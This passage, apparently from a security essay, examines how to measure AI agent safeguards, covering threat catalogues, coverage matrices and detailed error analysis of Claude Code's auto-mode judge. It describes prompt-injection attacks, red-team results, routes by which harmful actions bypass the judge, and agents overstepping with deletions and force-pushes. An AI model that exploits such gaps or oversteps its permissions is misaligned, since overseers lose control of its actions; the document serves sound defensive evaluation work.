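To learn how many of the 54 blocked tickets would have caused a leak, the team has to repeat the test with the rules off. The agent then leaks records in response to 30 of the 100 tickets and ignores the instructions in the other 70. With the rules on, 46 tickets reach the agent and 18 of them cause a leak, so the rules prevent 12 leaks. The other 42 tickets they block contain crude instructions that the agent would have ignored. The company could truthfully advertise 200 rules or a 60% detection rate, but the rules reduce leaks by only 40%, and 18% of the attacks still succeed.

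To get from there to harm prevented, the company would need to know how many such tickets arrive and how much harm each leak does. Suppose that three arrive in a year and that they resemble the test tickets. The chance of a year without any leak would be about 34% with the rules off and 55% with them on, so a year without leaks would be weak evidence that the rules work. The number of alerts wouldn't show whether they work either. As Radack explains for antivirus software, a rise in detections may mean that there are more attacks or that detection has improved. A fall may mean that detection has got worse, that other safeguards are stopping attacks first, or that there are fewer attacks.

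## Listing the threat vectors and testing each one

The 18% in the last example applies only to instructions hidden in the text of support tickets, not to a hostile attachment, a malicious plug-in or an agent that emails the wrong customer. To describe how well the whole agent is protected, the team first needs to list the threat vectors that matter. This list provides a denominator, which a rule count lacks. Coverage is the share of those vectors, and of the variants within each, that the safeguards have stopped in tests.

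### Public lists of threats to agents

A team can start from several published lists. OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, hosts *SAF-MCP* (previously SAFE-MCP), the catalogue of attacks on the Model Context Protocol.

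| | OWASP Top 10 | MITRE ATLAS | SAFE-MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one entry is | A broad risk, such as an attacker hijacking the agent's goal | A method of attacking AI systems, including ones that aren't agents | A method of attacking agents that use the protocol |
| Size | 10 risks | 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques in November 2025 | 86 techniques |
| Grouping | None | 16 tactics (attackers' aims) | 14 tactics |
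| Main omission for someone testing an agent | The separate routes by which each risk can arise | Harm without an attacker | Harm without an attacker, and tools connected in other ways |

OpenSSF states a total of 85 techniques, but the rows of its table add up to 86. The ATLAS figures come from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* and may be out of date, because MITRE has updated the catalogue since.

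OWASP tied its entries to incidents, and its example of goal hijacking is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. That entry would also include an instruction on a web page or in a calendar invitation, and a safeguard that stops one of these attacks may be in a place the others never pass through. A tester therefore has to split the entry into separate vectors before it is of much use.

SAFE-MCP divides threats more finely, but unevenly. Eight of its techniques mention OAuth, a standard that lets one service use a person's account on another. Prompt injection "through various vectors" is a single technique, although a few others cover instructions hidden in particular places, such as tool descriptions and images. An agent that reads email from strangers may need more tests for the "various vectors" technique than for all eight that mention OAuth.

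ATLAS and SAFE-MCP also both describe what an adversary does, so neither has a natural place for Claude Code's accidental deletion of files through linked folders. OWASP's entries for tool misuse and rogue agents come closer, but a mistake about the contents of a disk doesn't fit them well either. Teams will usually have to add the agent's own errors to the list.

According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), ATLAS now grades the evidence behind each technique, starting with "feasible" for techniques that researchers have shown to work. The other two would benefit from similar grades, because a team that can't test everything can use them to decide where to begin.

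### How the choice of list changes the percentage

Suppose a company tests its safeguards against one SAFE-MCP technique under each tactic, and the safeguards stop every one. The company runs 13 tests, because one tactic, reconnaissance, has no techniques yet. From the same tests, it can accurately report that it covers 13 of the 13 tactics that have techniques (100%) or 13 of 86 techniques (15%).

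The percentage can also change while the safeguards stay the same. ATLAS had 66 techniques in October 2025 and 84 in November. A product that stopped 60 of the original 66 would have dropped from 91% to 71%, unless it also stopped some of the new ones.

An agent without a browser doesn't need protection from web pages, so a company can reasonably remove web-page attacks from its threat list. But removing entries also raises the score. A company that stops 30 of the 86 SAFE-MCP techniques covers 35% of the list, and if it declares 40 of the others irrelevant, its coverage rises to 65%. The company should keep the removed entries visible and give a reason for each that an outsider can check.

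Reports on ordinary corporate security give very different impressions depending on whether they count all known attack techniques or only the relevant ones. Help Net Security's *Enterprise SIEMs miss 79% of known MITRE ATT&CK techniques* reports results from CardinalOps, which examined the systems organisations use to collect logs and raise alerts. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Enterprise SIEMs Miss 79% of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* adds that the data came from hundreds of live systems with more than 13,000 different rules. Markovic's *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (2026) reports research that found gaps in one in three *relevant* techniques. The two studies used different data, so the denominator may explain only part of the difference. Markovic's article also reports that 47% of the 14,652 detections in the research needed fixing, a problem that neither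 coverage figure measures.

### How ATT&CK coverage became a count of labels

Listing threats is better than listing rules, but it can also become a box-ticking exercise. The *SAFE-MCP Community Recap* (2025) presents SAFE-MCP as a checklist that security chiefs can "tick off". The history of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, suggests what may happen next.

ATT&CK has three levels. A tactic is an attacker's aim, such as stealing passwords. A technique is a general way of achieving that aim, and a procedure is how a particular attacker used the technique. Security companies label their detection rules with techniques, and many advertise the share of techniques that have at least one rule.

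Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024), in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, examined whether this share is a sound measure of security. They analyzed the rules that three commercial products had in October 2022, when ATT&CK had 191 techniques.

| Product | Labelled rules | Techniques covered | Share of all techniques | Share with high-risk rules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
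| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% | No risk scores available |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% | 25% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% | 26% |

Splunk had almost twice as many rules as Elastic but covered only eight more techniques. Sigma, a crowdsourced collection of 2,195 rules, covered 79% of techniques. Virkud and colleagues analysed it separately because its rules may not go through uniform quality checks.

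The last column is more worrying because coverage fell by about half without the low- and medium-risk rules, for both products that publish risk scores. A risk score combines how likely an alert is to mean a real attack with how much damage the attack could do, and analysts tend to leave low-scoring alerts until last. Carbon Black publishes severity scores, and its coverage fell from 55% to 46% when only the high-severity rules counted. The size of these drops depends on the cut-offs, which are approximations borrowed from a scale for software vulnerabilities. Coverage of tactics barely fell, from 14 out of 14 to 13 for Splunk and from 13 to 12 for Elastic.

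The rules were also spread very unevenly across techniques. Carbon Black had 142 rules for a single technique, in which attackers run malicious code through a program that the operating system trusts. Between 10% and 13% of techniques had just one rule. A technique counts once towards coverage whether it has one rule or 142.

All three products left 53 of the techniques uncovered. Three researchers read MITRE's descriptions of these techniques and looked for likely reasons, sometimes finding more than one. For 21 techniques, the known ways of detecting them don't work well, often because they would raise too many false alarms. Thirteen target infrastructure other than the computers these products watch. Eight take place on other people's platforms, such as when an attacker studies a company's social media. To cover every technique, a vendor would have to add rules that make its product worse,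 for example by raising too many false alarms.

Virkud and colleagues then found 37 threats, such as a named piece of malware, that at least two of the products had rules for. No two products shared a technique label for 19 of these threats, and the labels agreed completely for only one of the 37. In one case, Splunk and Elastic had nearly identical rules for suspicious use of a standard network tool, but Elastic labelled its rule as detecting an attacker's control of a machine, and Splunk labelled its rule as detecting data theft. A company that installed both rules could add two techniques to its coverage map even though the rules detect much the same behaviour.

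When Virkud and colleagues showed these results to MITRE, one staff member argued that inconsistent labels may not be a problem and could even be good. That is reasonable if labels are meant to help analysts understand alerts, since one action can serve several purposes. The inconsistency is much harder to defend if someone adds the labels up. MITRE itself advises against doing so, and tells users not to shout "Bingo" when they have covered a technique. But a firm that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that its customers often take 90% coverage to mean "90% secure".

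Virkud and colleagues studied only one type of product and read the rules without running attacks, so their results can't show which product stops more attacks. The results do show that two products can cover the same technique but detect different things.

### Counting the ways to carry out a technique

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has since proposed a better measure. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) introduces the idea of an implementation, a distinct way of carrying out a technique. The definition ignores incidental details such as file names.

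For example, attackers can keep malware running with a scheduled task, which is an instruction to Windows to run a program at a set time. They can create one with a command-line tool, a script or a task file, or by editing Windows' settings database directly. These methods all have the same result but leave different traces. If a technique has eight known implementations and a company's rules can detect two, the company's implementation coverage for that technique is 2/8.

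Suppose a company has rules for all ten techniques on its list, but the rules detect only two of the eight implementations of each. Its technique coverage is 100%, while its implementation coverage is 20 out of 80, or 25%.

Feffer adds two measures of a detection's quality, robustness and precision. Robustness is how hard the detection is for an attacker to avoid, and precision is how well it separates attacks from ordinary activity. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* (2025) grades robustness on five levels, from values an attacker can change at will up to behaviour the attack technique requires.

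Detection rules that are harder to evade often raise more false alarms. A rule that looks for the file name of a known piece of malware is precise, but the attacker can rename the file. A rule that flags every new scheduled task is much harder to avoid, but administrators create such tasks all the time. MITRE has started to test for false alarms in its evaluations of security products. According to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, one of the tests consists entirely of harmless activity.

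To apply these measures at scale, the Center used a language model to sort material from ATT&CK and Atomic Red Team, a public library of small attack tests, into a catalogue of implementations. A program called the Detection Coverage Calculator then reads a company's rules and works out which implementations they should detect and how good the detections are.

In *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test*, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense tried its approach on 144 Sigma rules that use Windows security logs and found that ATT&CK labels alone do not show how deep or how good the coverage is. A second case study, in the Center's *Blog Posts*, examined the behaviour of the hacking group Volt Typhoon. It found that high technique coverage can hide gaps in implementation coverage and weaknesses in robustness and precision.

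Still, 2/8 is a calculation from the text of the rules. A rule that should detect something may fail because a log is missing or someone has switched the rule off. Adversa made many wrong predictions from scanners' source code, which is a good reason to run the attacks as well. The denominator also includes only known implementations and gives them equal weight, even if attackers use one of them nine times out of ten.

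### What would have to change for attacks written in language

The Center designed its calculator for Windows logs, and applying the method to prompt injection would require several changes. The first is to define an implementation as a combination of the route by which the text arrives, the way it is disguised and what it tries to make the agent do. This is more practical than counting each wording of an instruction separately, because the possible wordings are endless. Four routes (such as an email or a tool description), five disguises (such as translation or text inside an image) and three goals would give 60 implementations.

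The team would also have to record the result for each implementation as a rate. A Windows rule normally gives the same result for the same event, but a language model may follow an instruction in one run and ignore it in the next, or follow one wording but not another. Testing each of the 60 implementations with 20 differently worded attempts would take 1,200 runs. The team could then report how many of the 60 stay below a miss rate it chose beforehand.

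Robustness carries over quite naturally. The table suggests how the five levels might apply to an injected instruction to leak a client's data.

| Level | What the detection depends on in MITRE's scheme | Possible equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Values that change easily, such as a file name | A stock phrase in the injected text |
| 2 | A tool the attacker brings along | The template of a known attack kit |
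| 3 | A tool already on the system | A call to the agent's "forward email" tool |
| 4 | Behaviour that some implementations need | Client data in any outgoing email |
| 5 | Behaviour that every implementation needs | Client data leaving by any channel |

Most rules that search for suspicious wording would be at the bottom of this scale. For conventional attacks, Security Boulevard (2026) similarly recommends looking for what stays the same however the attacker carries out the technique.

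Precision is harder because an agent that emails a client's file to an accountant may be doing exactly what its user wanted. Some ATT&CK techniques also look the same as normal activity. Cunningham (2026) describes the Center's guidance on the minimum logs needed to tell the two apart, and a score for how much confidence those logs justify. For an agent, the useful context would be what the user asked for and where the recipient's address came from. If the address first appeared in an email from a stranger, the action is more suspicious.

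The logs therefore have to change as well. A Windows log can record that a program connected to a server, but not which email led the agent to do it. The team would need to log everything the agent read, and where it came from, alongside each tool call. Some of the groundwork for tests already exists. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) has developed code that imitates attacks on AI systems, beginning with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, and plans to release it publicly.

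### A coverage matrix for an email agent

A hypothetical accounting firm uses an agent that reads incoming email, looks up client files, sends replies and keeps notes from one session to the next. The agent also has a calendar plug-in. The firm has four safeguards: a screen on incoming text, a model judge that reviews tool calls, limits on the agent's permissions, and an employee who must approve any email with an attachment.

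A coverage matrix has a row for each threat vector and a column for each safeguard. Each cell has one of four marks:

- *Removed by design* means that the agent lacks the ability it would need to cause this harm.
- *Tested* means that someone has run harmful cases against the safeguard and recorded how many it missed.
- *Mapped* means that someone believes the safeguard applies but nobody has tested it.
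- *Open* means that the safeguard does nothing about this vector.

| Threat vector | Text screen | Model judge | Permission limits | Employee approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the text of an email | Tested: missed 30 of 100 | Tested: missed 12 of 100 | Open | Mapped |
| Instructions in an image attachment | Open | Tested: missed 14 of 50 | Open | Mapped |
| A false note planted in the agent's memory | Open | Mapped | Open | Mapped |
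| A malicious update to the calendar plug-in | Open | Open | Mapped | Open |
| The agent sends a file to the wrong client | Open | Tested: missed 17 of 20 | Open | Tested: missed 9 of 20 |
| The agent deletes emails while tidying up | Open | Mapped | Removed by design | Open |

Every row has at least one cell that isn't open, so the firm could claim to cover six of six threat vectors. If only tests and removal by design count, the figure is four of six. If the firm also requires that at least one safeguard miss no more than 20% of cases, the figure is two of six (deletion and instructions in the text of an email). The last figure is closest to what a client would understand by "covered", so a coverage percentage should always come with the rule for counting a row.

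A mapped cell is a guess that testing can prove wrong. Suppose the firm assumed the employee would catch stolen client data, because data usually leaves as an attachment. In the first test, the agent pastes the data into the email body instead, and the request for approval never appears. The cell in the first row should then read "tested", with a poor result.

A tested cell can also hide a gap. The screen's 30 misses in the first row might be 2 of 50 emails in English and 28 of 50 in other languages. If many of the firm's clients write in Spanish, the row should be split in two. A row is worth splitting whenever its variants produce very different results or need different fixes.

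Each cell describes one safeguard. Multiplying the 30% and the 12% in the first row gives the share of emails that get past both the screen and the judge only if the two miss emails independently of each other. The rates shouldn't be averaged into a single score, because a good result on stolen data doesn't make up for files that go to the wrong client.

The matrix can also show where to spend money. Only one cell in the plug-in row isn't open, and nobody has tested that cell. A second text screen would leave that row unchanged, although it would add one to the firm's count of safeguards.

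### Threats that aren't on the list

No list of threat vectors is complete. MITRE's staff told Virkud and colleagues that ATT&CK contains only behaviour that people have repeatedly verified, and that the biggest misconception about it is that it contains every attack. Lists of threats to agents often grow after incidents. After incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous supervision, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) mapped them to ATLAS and found techniques that were new to the catalogue.

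The accounting firm can reduce this dependence by starting from the agent instead of the list. It can write down everything the agent reads and everything the agent can do, ask how each input could lead to each harmful action, and then check the result against the public lists. This will find routes specific to the firm, but it can still miss an input that nobody realised the agent reads.

Two teams working separately can estimate how many threat vectors they have both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 vectors and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's 20. If it also found half of all the vectors that exist, there must be about 30. Together the teams have found 25 distinct vectors, so about five remain. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. The calculation assumes that the teams' searches are independent and that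 every vector is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will tend to find the obvious vectors, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Five is therefore better treated as a minimum.

The matrix should also have a row for attacks that fit no other row. To fill it in, the firm assumes that an attacker has gained full control of the agent by some unknown route and asks which limits would still hold. The firm can't count on the text screen, because the attack may not arrive as text. The agent still can't delete anything, because it has no delete tool. The judge may help if it can recognise the harmful action regardless of its cause. In its work on OpenClaw, the Center looked for choke points, techniques that attackers rely on in many different attacks. For the email agent, the obvious choke point is the use of the tool that sends email, since most ways of stealing client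 data require it.

### Keeping the matrix current

A test result applies only to the configuration that the team tested. If the firm changes the model, the judge's instructions or the agent's tools, the affected cells should go back from "tested" to "mapped" until someone repeats the tests. Each cell therefore needs a date and a record of the configuration tested. A new tool can also bring back a threat that had been removed by design. If the firm later lets the agent delete emails, for example, the last row will depend on a judge that nobody has tested for this purpose.

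The public lists also change. MITRE's April *Updates* (2026) announced that ATT&CK's "Defense Evasion" tactic had been split in two. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* explains that MITRE also revoked the "Impair Defenses" technique and divided its contents among new entries. That technique was among the ten with the most rules in the products that Virkud and colleagues studied, so many older labels now refer to an entry that no longer exists, though MITRE has published a conversion table. The October edition of *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the main part of ATT&CK.

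For this reason, the firm is safer giving its rows their own names and recording the matching entries from public lists beside them. When a list changes, the team updates the reference and checks whether the new entries describe anything the agent is exposed to. The row and its test results stay in place. An incident, even at another company, should also prompt a review. If it fits an existing row, the team can add it to that row's tests. If it doesn't, the matrix needs a new row, with every cell initially marked "open" or "mapped".

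## Measuring how often one safeguard misses and how often it blocks harmless work

Claude Code's auto mode is a useful case for measuring a single safeguard because Anthropic has published error rates for its model judge, and several outside teams have since tested it. Many people also depend on auto mode, which Anthropic made the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026.

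Auto mode launched with more than twenty block rules in four groups. Using the same rules, Anthropic measured a miss rate of 17% on one collection of dangerous actions and 5.7% on another. You could not work out either rate from the number of rules.

### The March 2026 tests

Anthropic measured the judge's false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised. The real cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later.

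| Test set | Size | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The judge works in two stages. First, the model gives a one-word verdict, under instructions to lean towards blocking. An action that passes runs at once. If the model flags the action, it reads the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides. Only the final instruction changes, so the system can reuse most of the computation from the first reading, and the second reading needs less.

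The second stage sees only flagged actions, so it can release an action but can't block one that the first stage passed. Adding it can only reduce false alarms and increase misses. Of 10,000 harmless calls, the first stage would flag 850 and the second would release about 810, leaving 40 blocked. Of the 1,000 leaks, the first stage flagged 982, and the second wrongly released 39 of those, or about one in 25. It wrongly released about one in nine of the flagged overreaching actions.

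A vendor could make a two-stage safeguard look better by quoting the miss rate of the first stage alone and the false-alarm rate of both stages together, even though no safeguard has that pair of rates.

### Errors about consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the dangerous action, such as a deletion or a force-push, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. It didn't check how far the apparent permission extended. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) as permission for a force-push, or treat one earlier approval as covering a similar action.

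This probably explains much of the gap between 17% and 5.7%. Sending passwords to an unknown server is wrong under almost any request, but some requests may justify a deletion. Another rule describing dangerous deletions would not help a judge that already identifies a deletion as dangerous.

Anthropic tried rewording the judge's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It also tried changing what the judge reads. A version given only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the judge worse at judging the overreaching actions.

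### How much 52 cases can reveal

A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions means about nine misses. Another 52 actions of the same kind might have produced six or thirteen. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. One common version, the Wilson interval, takes the observed rate p and the number of cases n:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

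With z = 1.96, the method produces a range that contains the true rate about 95% of the time. For nine misses in 52, the range is roughly 9% to 30%. For the synthetic leaks it is 4.4% to 7.3%, and for the false alarms 0.3% to 0.5%. The first rate has the widest range, so it is the least certain of the three, although it matters most to someone worried about an overreaching agent.

A team needs about 220 cases to estimate a miss rate near 17% to within five percentage points, and about 600 to estimate it to within three. These cases are hard to collect because, as Anthropic points out, Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone has to notice and label it.

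The interval only accounts for chance. The 52 actions include only overreach that someone noticed, and a judge may miss unnoticed overreach more often. Anthropic also used the same 52 actions to tune the first stage and to choose what the judge reads, which tends to make the measured miss rate too low. The miss rate on new cases is therefore probably higher than 17%, by an unknown amount.

### How many blocks are genuine

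Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, most of the calls the judge blocks can be harmless, because harmless calls vastly outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose that 10 calls in 10,000 are dangerous. With a miss rate of 17%, the judge blocks about 8 of them. It also blocks 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless calls, which is about 40. Only about one in six of the calls it blocks is therefore dangerous.

If a share d of calls is dangerous, and a safeguard has miss rate m and false-alarm rate f, the share of blocked calls that are dangerous is d(1 − m) / (d(1 − m) + (1 − d)f). This share depends heavily on d, the base rate.

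| Dangerous calls per 10,000 | Blocked correctly | Blocked wrongly | Genuine share of blocks | Dangerous calls missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 2% | 0.2 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 40 | 17% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% | 17 |

The base rate also helps developers judge whether the second stage is worthwhile. At 10 dangerous calls in 10,000, the first stage alone would block about 850 harmless calls, and only 1% of the calls it blocked would be dangerous. Adding the second stage avoids about 810 of those false blocks but lets through roughly one more dangerous call. Most developers would probably accept that, but a company whose agent can delete a production database might not.

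For the same reason, a large number of blocks is poor evidence of protection. In its August article, Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a block, and calls this "evidence it's doing real work". But if every session made 26 calls, all harmless, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would produce a block in about 10% of sessions. Someone would have to check a sample of Gusto's blocks to estimate how many stopped something dangerous.

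### The August 2026 tests

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared a set of successful attacks with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the judge, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo tested the judge again with attacks Anthropic hadn't seen. Across the shared and unseen attacks, the judge's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

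The unseen attacks are better evidence, because Anthropic could adjust the judge to fit the others. The new version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version had missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new one would miss about 8% (half of the 12%, plus 2% of the remaining 88%). Most of the improvement therefore seems to extend to new attacks.

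Anthropic doesn't give the number of attacks, so a reader can't calculate a confidence interval. It also doesn't give the new version's false-alarm rate, so some of the improvement could come from blocking more actions overall, including harmless ones. The 17%, 12% and 7% don't form a single trend, because the 17% comes from Claude's own overreaching, while Apollo designed its attacks to find where the judge fails. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

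Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each one and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because these are percentages of flagged sessions rather than all sessions, they are weaker evidence for auto mode than they appear. If the systems flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode. Nothing suggests that they did, but the two percentages don't rule it out.

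### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to run a prompt injection test with 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as data theft or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review, 42 of 720 succeeded (5.83%).

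Observing no successes doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n. For 720 attempts, the bound is about 0.4%.

However, this calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. An attack that has failed once against a model will probably fail again in the same scenario, so nine more tries provide less information than nine new scenarios would. If the repeats add no information, the test has only 72 independent attempts and the bound is about 4%, ten times higher.

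The right figure lies between these. Statisticians estimate the effective number of attempts as 720/(1 + 9ρ), where ρ is the correlation between repeats of a scenario. A correlation of 0.5 would give about 131 attempts and a bound of 2.3%. We can't estimate the correlation from a test with no successes, because every outcome is the same. Codex's results could give some indication, since its 42 successes might come from five scenarios that worked almost every time or from 42 that each worked once. Vendors should therefore publish results for each scenario as well as the total.

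Related test cases also widen the confidence interval in ordinary accuracy tests. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines security rules that developers write in their agents' instruction files. The 50 files it tested contained 95 such rules, and its automatic search found 63 of them, or 66%. If the 95 rules were independent, the interval would be 56% to 75%. The paper's interval, which accounts for similarities between rules in the same file, is 49% to 82%, about as wide as 30 independent rules would give.

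*Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) reports no false alarms in 10,000 samples and gives an upper bound of about 0.04% on the false-alarm rate, which is better practice than reporting the rate as zero. But the samples came from templates, so the effective sample size may be much smaller than 10,000.

Another reason not to give auto mode too much credit for the 720 failed attacks is that Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all attacks on their own, which left almost nothing for the judge to stop. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, attacks succeeded against the models only 0.09% of the time on average, or less than once in 720 attempts.

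The attacks' designers had also optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models tested. Every tested model therefore faced unfamiliar attacks, which is reasonable for comparing models. But an attack developed for one model may work less well on another, and a real attacker can adapt to the target.

### Independent attacks on auto mode

Nineteen days after Anthropic's article, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), published *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. He reported that when a user asked Opus 5 in auto mode to summarise a website, it ran an attacker's code in 60% to 80% of a small number of runs. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the counts as three of five runs for the main attack, and three of five and four of five for two versions of another attack.

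The interval for three successes in five is about 23% to 88%, so the attack's success rate is very uncertain, but even 23% is far above the 4% bound from the earlier test. The results are compatible because the 4% bound applies to the average success rate of attacks like those in the 72 scenarios, whereas Rehberger designed an attack specifically for this product. An attacker who finds one attack that usually works can succeed even if the average is low.

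The attack also may not belong to the category that Trajectory Labs tested. Willison (2026), a developer who writes about AI security, later accepted a reader's correction that the attack was not a classic prompt injection, because Claude never obeyed malicious instructions from the website. A test set of only hidden instructions might not include any attacks like this one.

In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the judge blocked Claude's command. This mistake adds no more to the false-alarm rate than blocking a command that tidies up spacing in a file. A team that measures false alarms should therefore also record how much harm the worst ones cause.

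The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a separate attack in which Claude Code, in auto mode with its default configuration, ran an attacker's code while reviewing a software library for security problems. The attack also worked on Codex with Auto-review. This proof of concept shows that such an attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed.

According to Crosley's summary, Anthropic told Rehberger that the judge is a best-effort measure, not a security guarantee, and that isolating the agent is the real boundary. According to wunderwuzzi, Anthropic's Boris Cherny had posted a stronger claim, that layered defences could reduce the success rate of unseen indirect injections to about zero. But the August article also warned that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and advised users to review high-stakes changes themselves.

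### Actions the judge never sees

Some dangerous actions never reach the judge. Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules, such as one that allows every Python command, but keeps narrower ones. Anthropic acknowledges in its configuration guide that a narrow rule can let through a destructive option that its author didn't anticipate. An optional setting sends nearly all shell commands to the judge regardless of the allow rules, but this adds some delay. Even with that setting, edits inside the project folder bypass the judge.

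In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 software operations requests that were deliberately vague about details such as which files or services it could change. They compared each of the 253 resulting changes with an answer key. The judge did not check 93 of the changes (36.8%) because they were edits inside the project folder.

Among the changes that reached the judge, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Including the harmful changes that bypassed it, the miss rate was 81.0% (interval 73.8% to 87.4%). The two miss rates imply that about 36% of the harmful changes bypassed the judge, so even a perfect judge would have left a miss rate of about 36%.

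The problem was worst when Claude had to clean up old files. It often couldn't use the expected command-line tool, so it edited the underlying records directly, and 92.9% of the harmful changes in these tasks were not blocked. Such direct edits may be less common where the usual tools work. Still, a team should report one miss rate for the actions its judge examines and another for all harmful actions.

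### When the test contains rules nobody stated

Ji and colleagues attribute the difference between their 81% and Anthropic's 17% to different workloads. A later study suggests what made theirs so difficult. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 requests on a newer version of Claude Code and counted only actions that reached the judge. (This is not the team that built SkillGate.)

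The judge missed 13 of 24 actions that went beyond what the answer key permitted, and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones. That means it blocked 46% of the forbidden actions and 37% of the permitted ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers submitted the same 24 actions twice more, the judge missed 10 and then 16. A model judge's miss rate can vary considerably even on the same cases, which is a reason to repeat a test and publish every run.

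The study also covered Codex and a third coding agent, Qwen Code. Of the 143 forbidden actions the three agents proposed, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old files from a range of tickets, and a judge could not have known that the answer key permits deleting only that user's own files.

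Stating in the requests what the agent was allowed to do reduced Claude Code's misses from 16 to 2 out of 24. False alarms also fell, from 42% to 2%, so the improvement didn't come from blocking more. This supports Anthropic's finding that the judge's mistakes are mainly about consent. However, the researchers took the statements from the answer key, and real users would probably write less complete ones.

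Replacing the judge with a stronger model reduced misses almost as much, from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24. But the stronger model had refused every second-stage request, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. The miss rate alone would have made this malfunction look like an improvement, but false alarms rose from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 permitted actions.

### How a change of test data shifts the rate

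A miss rate is an average over the cases in a test, so it changes with the mix of cases. At the March rates, auto mode would have a miss rate of 6.8% on a test with nine leaks for every overreaching action. The same judge would have a miss rate of 15.9% if those proportions were reversed. A company can correct for this by recording results separately for each type of harm and weighting them to match its own incidents, if it has enough incidents to know the proportions.

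Weighting doesn't help if the new cases are harder in a way the old test didn't cover. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used two benchmarks to test six existing systems for approving an agent's commands. Three were guardrail classifiers, models that sort text into safe and unsafe. They measured the share of tasks that ended in harm, which depends on the agent's choices as well as the safeguard's misses.

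| Benchmark | Dangerous tasks | Where the danger lies | Tasks ending in harm, across the six systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABER | 682 | Development requests that cause harm if the agent carries them out naively | 14.8% to 21.2% |
| YoloFS-Ext | 102 | Inside a tool that a harmless-looking command runs | 35.3% to 94.1% |

The agent used the same model throughout, but the commands differed in whether their text revealed their effects. For example, a standard command for clearing out build files follows instructions in a separate project file, which might delete only temporary files or might delete the source code. A classifier that reads only the command cannot tell which. Each dangerous task in YoloFS-Ext has a harmless twin with an identical request and command, and the systems that relied on text blocked the dangerous commands and their twins alike.

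Wu and colleagues were also testing their own system, Caper, which runs each command in a sandbox and examines the effects before approving it. Caper let harm through in 6.7% of SABER tasks and 7.8% of YoloFS-Ext tasks. They built YoloFS-Ext around the weakness that Caper addresses, so Caper's lead on that benchmark is unsurprising. Auto mode was one of the six existing systems, but it ran with an OpenAI model as its judge, so the results don't directly apply to Anthropic's product. Even so, a buyer who had seen only the SABER results would have badly underestimated the risk from hidden effects.

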